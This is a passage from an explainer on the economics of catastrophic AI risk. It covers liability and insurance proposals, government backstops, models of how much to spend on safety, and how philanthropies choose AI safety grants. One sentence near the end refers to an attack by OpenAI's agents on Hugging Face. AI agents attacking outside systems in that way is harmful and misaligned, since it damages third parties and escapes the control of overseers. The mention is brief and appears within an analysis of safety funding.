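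Other proposals spread the cost across the industry. Friedman (2025) would make AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage. In the version on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the companies would jointly pay whatever the company at fault could not, in proportion to how risky each one was. If damage came to $500 billion and the company at fault could pay only $100 billion, a rival with a quarter of the industry's risk would owe $100 billion. This would give companies a strong reason to watch one another. But the suggested measures of riskiness include computing power and revenue, which reflect a company's size more than how careful it is, so a careful large company could owe more than a reckless small one.

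AI companies could also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as American nuclear operators do. Dattani (2026) suggests in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that an AI mutual could enforce safety standards, review incidents and share the cost of safety research. The mutual would know far more about the technology than outside investors do. But its members would have to open their systems to their closest rivals, and a catastrophe that bankrupted one member might also ruin the others.

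A government could require AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance. Insurers facing a new risk usually sell a little cover and adjust the price as claims come in. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a mandate for catastrophic cover would end this, because an insurer that could lose a lot on the first claim would have to study the danger beforehand. The largest developers could probably afford the high premiums, but a mandate can't give insurers and investors more capacity, so the required cover would still have to be far below $1 trillion.

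### Government as insurer of last resort

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers quickly stopped covering terrorism. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, and major construction projects stopped. Insurers returned after the government eventually agreed to share the cost of future terrorist attacks. Trout and colleagues estimate that the 2001 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which lost lives made up only $14 billion and lost property $42 billion. They fear a similar freeze after an AI disaster, in which $100 billion of direct damage could lead to several trillion dollars in lost output.

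Congress set up a liability scheme for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current version, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident, and the owners of all the country's reactors jointly cover about the next $13 billion. Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering the rest, but the Act only limits the industry's liability and commits Congress to consider how to compensate victims. No American accident has caused enough damage to require the reactor owners' joint contribution. If an AI disaster costing $1 trillion fell under the same limits, private money would cover about 1.4% of it.

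Government backing can encourage risk-taking, because companies keep the profits from a gamble while taxpayers bear the worst losses. The terrorism scheme charges insurers nothing in advance, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking. Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, but any insurer of rare disasters would make a profit until the first one happened. Defenders of government schemes reply that taxpayers already carry the risk without being paid for it, since no government could credibly promise to leave the victims of a catastrophe without help. On this view, a scheme that charges for the protection would discourage risk-taking.

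*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging AI developers a compulsory fee based on the danger they create. Since nobody has data on AI catastrophes, the government would estimate the danger by surveying experts, including the developers. Each expert would give an estimate and predict what the others would say, and the scheme would reward answers that were more common than the group had predicted. Honesty is the best strategy under certain assumptions, but these may not hold for a handful of developers with billions at stake, who could agree to give a low number.

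The fee has a big advantage over insurance, because the developer pays before anything goes wrong and so has a reason to reduce the danger even if nobody could collect afterwards. It is a tax on risk, like a carbon tax. Its weakness is that it depends on an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, experts who put the yearly chance at 0.01% would justify a fee of $1 billion, and those who put it at 1% would justify $100 billion. Congress has yet to settle who should be liable for harm from the most advanced AI. Some officials and companies oppose any cap on liability because they think the fear of lawsuits makes developers careful, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

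### Which AI harms could have a price?

Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen sorted AI losses by how easily insurers could cover them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Errors with a clear cause and a limited cost look insurable. Failures that hit many organisations at once, losses with no clear culprit and extreme events with no historical record are much harder to insure. The table extends this sorting to the largest harms.

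| Harm | Evidence on how often it happens | Do losses arrive together? | What could put a price on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives one company's customers wrong information | A growing number of claims | Rarely | Ordinary insurance with a limit |
| An agent breaks into another company | A few cases, plus tests | Sometimes | Specialist insurance and lawsuits |
| A flaw in a popular model stops thousands of businesses | No comparable event | Yes | Mutuals and catastrophe bonds, for a small part of the loss |
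| An AI-assisted attack costs trillions | None | Yes | Fees or punitive damages, based on estimates |
| Human extinction | None | Everyone's at once | Fees at most |

Even where insurance exists, its price may leave out the worst outcomes. Suppose a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. An insurer with a $50 million policy limit would save $50,000 a year on average, while society would save $1 billion. If checking the measure costs more than $50,000 a year, the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it. It has more reason to care about lawsuits and bad publicity, which are frequent enough to affect its profits. A developer could therefore get a low premium by making its chatbot polite and tightening its contracts, without reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

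Insurance can also discourage companies from recording problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House group on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes use an internal report of a safety problem to deny a company's executives coverage when they are sued personally. Fear of losing coverage might lead executives to fix safety problems, or to prevent employees from recording them.

Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* is more sceptical of the whole effort. Economists use "risk" for dangers whose odds people can calculate, and the threats from advanced AI are too new and poorly understood for that, so buyers and sellers have no basis for agreeing on a price. This is a strong objection to selling large policies now, but a weaker one to a government fee, because charging nothing in effect sets the price of the danger at zero.

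For extinction, a fee fails as a price for a different reason. Jones's value of $250,000 for a year of life implies about $10 million for a person with 40 years left, or $3.4 quadrillion for everyone in the United States. A developer whose systems had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing all of them would owe $340 billion a year, about five times Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. No developer could pay that, so the fee would in effect ban any system that dangerous. A government that believed the estimate could ban such systems directly, without having to agree on the value of 340 million lives.

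## How do philanthropies and governments decide what to spend on distant risks?

A fee could make AI developers pay for the danger they create, but governments and philanthropies still have to fund protection that nobody can sell. If a researcher found a reliable way to keep AI systems under human control, everyone would benefit but almost nobody would pay her for it. Coefficient Giving (2025), a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, sees AI safety as a classic case for philanthropy.

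Governments also have some incentive to pay, but it is too weak. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counts only its own citizens ignores about 96% of the people who would die if humanity went extinct.

### What a government will pay to save a life

American agencies start from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. Agencies call this amount the value of a statistical life and routinely set it at $10 million or more. A safety rule passes the cost-benefit test if it costs less than that for each death it prevents.

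American regulators compare the cost of a climate rule with the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. A rule that cuts emissions for $60 a ton would pass at the $190 the Biden administration used but fail at the $7 used in Trump's first term. Since 2009, the British government has instead valued a ton at what it would cost to meet the country's emissions targets. That avoids the argument over discount rates but assumes the targets are right.

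Climate damage can be priced per ton of carbon dioxide, but nobody can say how much damage one more chip or AI training run does, so a government has to estimate the damage from a whole catastrophe at once. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They prefer it to the longtermist argument, which rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because that argument would also demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now and a democratic government can't base its policy on it.

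### Jones's estimate for AI

The COVID-19 pandemic led Charles Jones to think this method could work for AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he writes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He grants that 4% may not have been the right amount. But if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person.

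His earlier model asked whether to build a dangerous AI. In this one, society will build it anyway and chooses what share of output, x, to spend on safety each year until a single moment of danger. The chance of extinction is then

R(x) = R₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−α × x)),

where R₀ is the chance with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. In the baseline, R₀ is 1%, the danger comes in ten years, and money can remove half of it. Spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of that removable part. A life is worth $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption, and future generations count for nothing. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

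| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output eliminates four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
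| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

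### How much risk does a billion dollars remove?

The result depends most on how much spending lowers the risk, and Jones has no evidence on that. He varies the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%. With the other inputs at their baseline, the best spending is 7.2% of GDP if that share is 20%, but zero if it is below about 15%.

The percentages also look too high on Jones's own figures. He values eliminating all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's output, yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's output and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but count only one of the ten years of spending. Counting all ten makes the best level of spending zero in every row of the table except the last, where it falls to about 5%.

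AI safety may still be worth funding, because Jones's model is a poor guide to small budgets. If the government counts only Americans alive today and values each life at $10 million, spending $1 billion is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers it by only about one in nine million. But that figure is an assumption, and in a field this small the first billions may well do far more than later ones. Even one in nine million would be enough if the government also valued each foreigner's life at $1 million.

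Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even more striking figure than Jones's average. They find that society would give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid catastrophe, even if the risk is around 1%, and they call underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". Because their calculation compares a risky AI with one that is certain to turn out well, it gives the most that society should pay for guaranteed safety, which nobody offers.

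### Why one catastrophe changes the case for averting another

Each of these estimates treats AI mostly on its own, but societies face several dangers at once. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that facing several at once can change which ones are worth averting. Suppose two disasters would each halve consumption at the same future date, and η is 2. If only one threatened, people would give up 33% of their consumption, now and at that date, to avert it. If both threatened, they would give up 40% to avert just one, because they would expect to be poorer and each remaining dollar would matter more. They would give up 60% to avert both, which is less than double the 40% they would give up to avert one.

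If averting each disaster costs 35%, averting either one alone passes a cost-benefit test, because the benefit is 40%. But after people have paid to avert one, averting the other is worth only 33% of what they have left, so they should accept the second disaster. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with three disasters, the best choice is to avert the second and third but not the first, although the first has by far the highest ratio of benefit to cost.

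Funders need to judge projects together only when the projects are large relative to the economy. A $1 billion safety programme barely affects the case for wind farms. But the $6.2 trillion a year that Abraham and colleagues say climate action needs by 2035 is about 5% of today's world output. Spending Jones's 8% on AI risk as well would make people noticeably poorer, so governments could no longer judge the two separately. Martin and Pindyck knew of no cost-benefit study of climate policy that had taken other catastrophes into account.

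Progress on one extinction risk makes work on another slightly more valuable. If two independent dangers each have a 10% chance of killing everyone, removing one raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, a gain of nine points. Removing the other then raises it to 100%, a gain of ten points.

### What counts as a good cause

Philanthropies can choose among all the world's problems, so many start by comparing causes. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* uses three tests: importance (how many people a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little attention and money it already gets) and tractability (whether more money would bring progress). Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding, so an extra dollar probably does more good against tuberculosis.

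Neglectedness is a strong argument for funding AI safety over climate change. An extra $10 million would increase AI safety's $1 billion of funding by 1%, but would increase the $2 trillion of climate finance by only 0.0005%. If a 1% increase did equal good in both fields, a dollar spent on AI safety would do 2,000 times as much good. However, most climate finance pays for things like solar farms, which a foundation wouldn't fund. Measured against the $24 billion category that includes climate philanthropy, AI safety's advantage is at most 24 times.

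Coefficient Giving now gives more weight to importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less to tractability, which it finds hard to predict. This change favors funding for AI safety, but it also gives less weight to the criterion most likely to show that money achieves little.

### A healthy year for $50

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a stricter test for individual grants, used mostly in global health. One unit of benefit is the value of $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and a healthy year of life counts as 100,000 units. A grant normally has to produce at least 2,000 units per dollar, or one healthy year for every $50. In a simplified example, a $350,000 grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint is expected to save about 23,000 healthy years, or around 6,500 units per dollar, after allowing for the chance that regulators never use it. A grant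 with a 10% chance of producing 30,000 units per dollar would also pass.

Applied to AI safety, the philanthropic test is about 200 times stricter than the government's, because a philanthropy can buy healthy years very cheaply in poor countries. Suppose 8 billion people would each lose 40 healthy years to extinction. At $50 per healthy year, preventing it for certain would be worth $16 trillion, so a $1 billion grant would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in 16,000. The government's test required a reduction of one in 3.4 million, though it counted only Americans. Counting future generations would make the philanthropic test much easier to pass.

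Coefficient Giving doesn't rely on such calculations for catastrophic risks, because it finds formal estimates for single grants less useful there. Its staff rank grants by judgement and by progress towards intermediate goals. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can check whether the last dollar spent on AI safety does as much good as the last dollar spent on malaria.

### Splitting money between moral views

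How much future people or animals matter is a moral question that more data won't settle, so Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* proposes dividing money among four broad outlooks: global health, global catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and a view that includes animals.

Splitting a budget between causes to hedge against moral uncertainty can reduce its expected benefit. Suppose an AI grant produces 10,000 units of benefit per dollar if future people count fully and 500 if they don't, while a health grant produces 2,000 either way. A funder who thinks both moral views are equally likely expects 5,250 units per dollar from AI and should put everything there. Splitting the money equally lowers that to 3,625. A philanthropy can't go bankrupt in the way an investor can, so it has less reason to hedge.

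Coefficient Giving replies that the average may be meaningless, because the outlooks disagree about what kind of thing has value and may have no common unit. It also gives a practical reason, that each field has a limited number of excellent projects. This reason is weaker for small donors, who are unlikely to run out of good projects in any field.

### How other funders choose

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and expects to distribute $20–40 million in its 2026 rounds. Most of this is for the main round, and $2–4 million is for a new round on climate change. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes its "Simulation Process", in which several evaluators each state how much good successive dollars would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how far to trust each evaluator, and software calculates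 the grants. An enthusiastic evaluator can get a project funded even if the others dislike it, which suits a field where experts disagree.

The OpenAI Foundation starts from what AI could achieve. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society prepare for AI's dangers. It expects to invest at least $1 billion in a year, but that sum also covers jobs and community programmes.

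Large climate foundations usually ask where money can cut the most emissions. ClimateWorks, which several American foundations set up in 2008, grew out of a study that ranked countries and industries by how many tons they could cut. The Bezos Earth Fund plans to spend $10 billion on climate and nature by 2030. Founders Pledge, whose members promise to give away part of what they earn from selling their companies, looks for gaps in climate spending, such as advocacy for technologies that investors overlook. Looking for such gaps is probably the best way for a small donor to help in a field that already receives $2 trillion.

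Governments rarely choose between such causes directly. Legislators set each agency's budget separately, so no one has to ask whether an agency's last dollar would do more good in another agency. In 2023, UK ministers gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research on controlling them. The institute mainly produces information about dangers, which companies have little reason to publish. Public research agencies mostly rely on other scientists to judge proposals, which favours established fields over new ones.

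### Give now or invest and give later?

A philanthropy that invests its money can give away more later. Waiting a year is worthwhile if

(1 + r) × (1 − d) × (1 − q) > 1,

where r is the return after inflation, d is the yearly fall in how much good a dollar does, and q is the chance that the opportunity disappears that year. Suppose r is 5%, d is zero, and safety grants become useless once transformative AI arrives. If that has a 50% chance of happening within 30 years, q is about 2.3% and the funder should wait. If it has a 50% chance within ten years, q is 6.7% and the funder should give now. The two choices are equal when the 50% point is about 14 years away. If each dollar also does 3% less good every year as new donors arrive, the break-even point moves to about 38 years, so even a funder with fairly long timelines should give now.

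Founders Pledge set up a fund in 2021 to invest for decades and give when the best opportunities come. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, is quickly increasing its spending. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its main reasons are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use the money that new donors may bring.

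Spending early can also produce a return. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS began with five fellows and now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. It reports that more than 80% of its former students work full-time on AI safety and security. But this is one of the funder's best examples, and many early grants presumably led nowhere.

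Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant to start an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder's main constraint is staff time, so moving faster may lead to more mistakes.

Climate funders have less reason than AI funders to fear that they will miss their chance by waiting. Warming depends mostly on total emissions over time, so cutting a ton of carbon dioxide in 2035 lowers temperatures in 2100 almost as much as cutting a ton today. Spending early still has advantages, because a gas plant built this year may run for decades and early support makes clean technology cheaper for later buyers.

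### Donors who own AI shares

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people with a financial stake in AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Coefficient Giving's main donors. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, although most of his fortune came from Facebook, which he co-founded. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

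Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026), which put each fortune at about $3.7 billion in January. The pledge was then worth about $21 billion. It was worth about $120 billion at November's offer price, fell to roughly $107 billion at the lowest price on 25 November, and rose to $175 billion by 3 December. The pledge isn't only for AI safety, but a charity that budgeted around a small part of it could have to lay off staff after a bad month for AI shares.

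The bigger worry is that donors may avoid funding work that would lower the value of their shares, such as campaigns for strict regulation. There is some evidence against this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares, who wants companies to stop developing superhuman AI, among its evaluators. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But outsiders can't see the grants a funder never considered. A rule against funding from anyone with AI wealth would leave the field with much less money.

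Donors could reduce the conflict by selling their AI shares, which would also protect their giving from a crash. But there is a serious argument for keeping some, because if AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise just when safety work is most urgent. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls this strategy "mission hedging". It works badly if shares crash for financial reasons while the technology keeps improving. This autumn's worries about debt showed that this could happen.

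### Guessed odds and disputed dangers

The probabilities behind these decisions are mostly guesses. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people can worry about AI's present and future harms together, and that a very large possible harm deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The second argument is sound for cheap precautions, but on its own it would justify spending on any disaster someone could imagine. A funder still needs some evidence that the danger is real and that the money would help.

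Another objection is that the danger is real but doesn't need much dedicated funding. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out the argument that AI can threaten humanity only through human frailty, that people already have other reasons to reduce that frailty, and that there is therefore little need to spend a lot on scenarios such as an AI takeover. The last step, which the paper calls open to debate, is the weak one. People can have other reasons to fix a problem and still spend too little on it, and it may be easier to build better safeguards into AI systems than to make people wiser.

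Warming is already doing harm, while experts dispute whether AI could cause extinction at all. Certainty about a problem is a good reason for governments to spend heavily on it, and they already spend heavily on climate. It is a weaker guide to where the next donation should go, since that depends on what the extra money changes. This is easier to estimate for climate grants, an advantage that funders miss if they look only at neglectedness. A foundation can count the coal plants that closed after a campaign and estimate how many would have closed anyway. An AI safety funder can count papers, researchers and flaws found in models, but if no catastrophe happens, it may never learn whether its grants were the reason.
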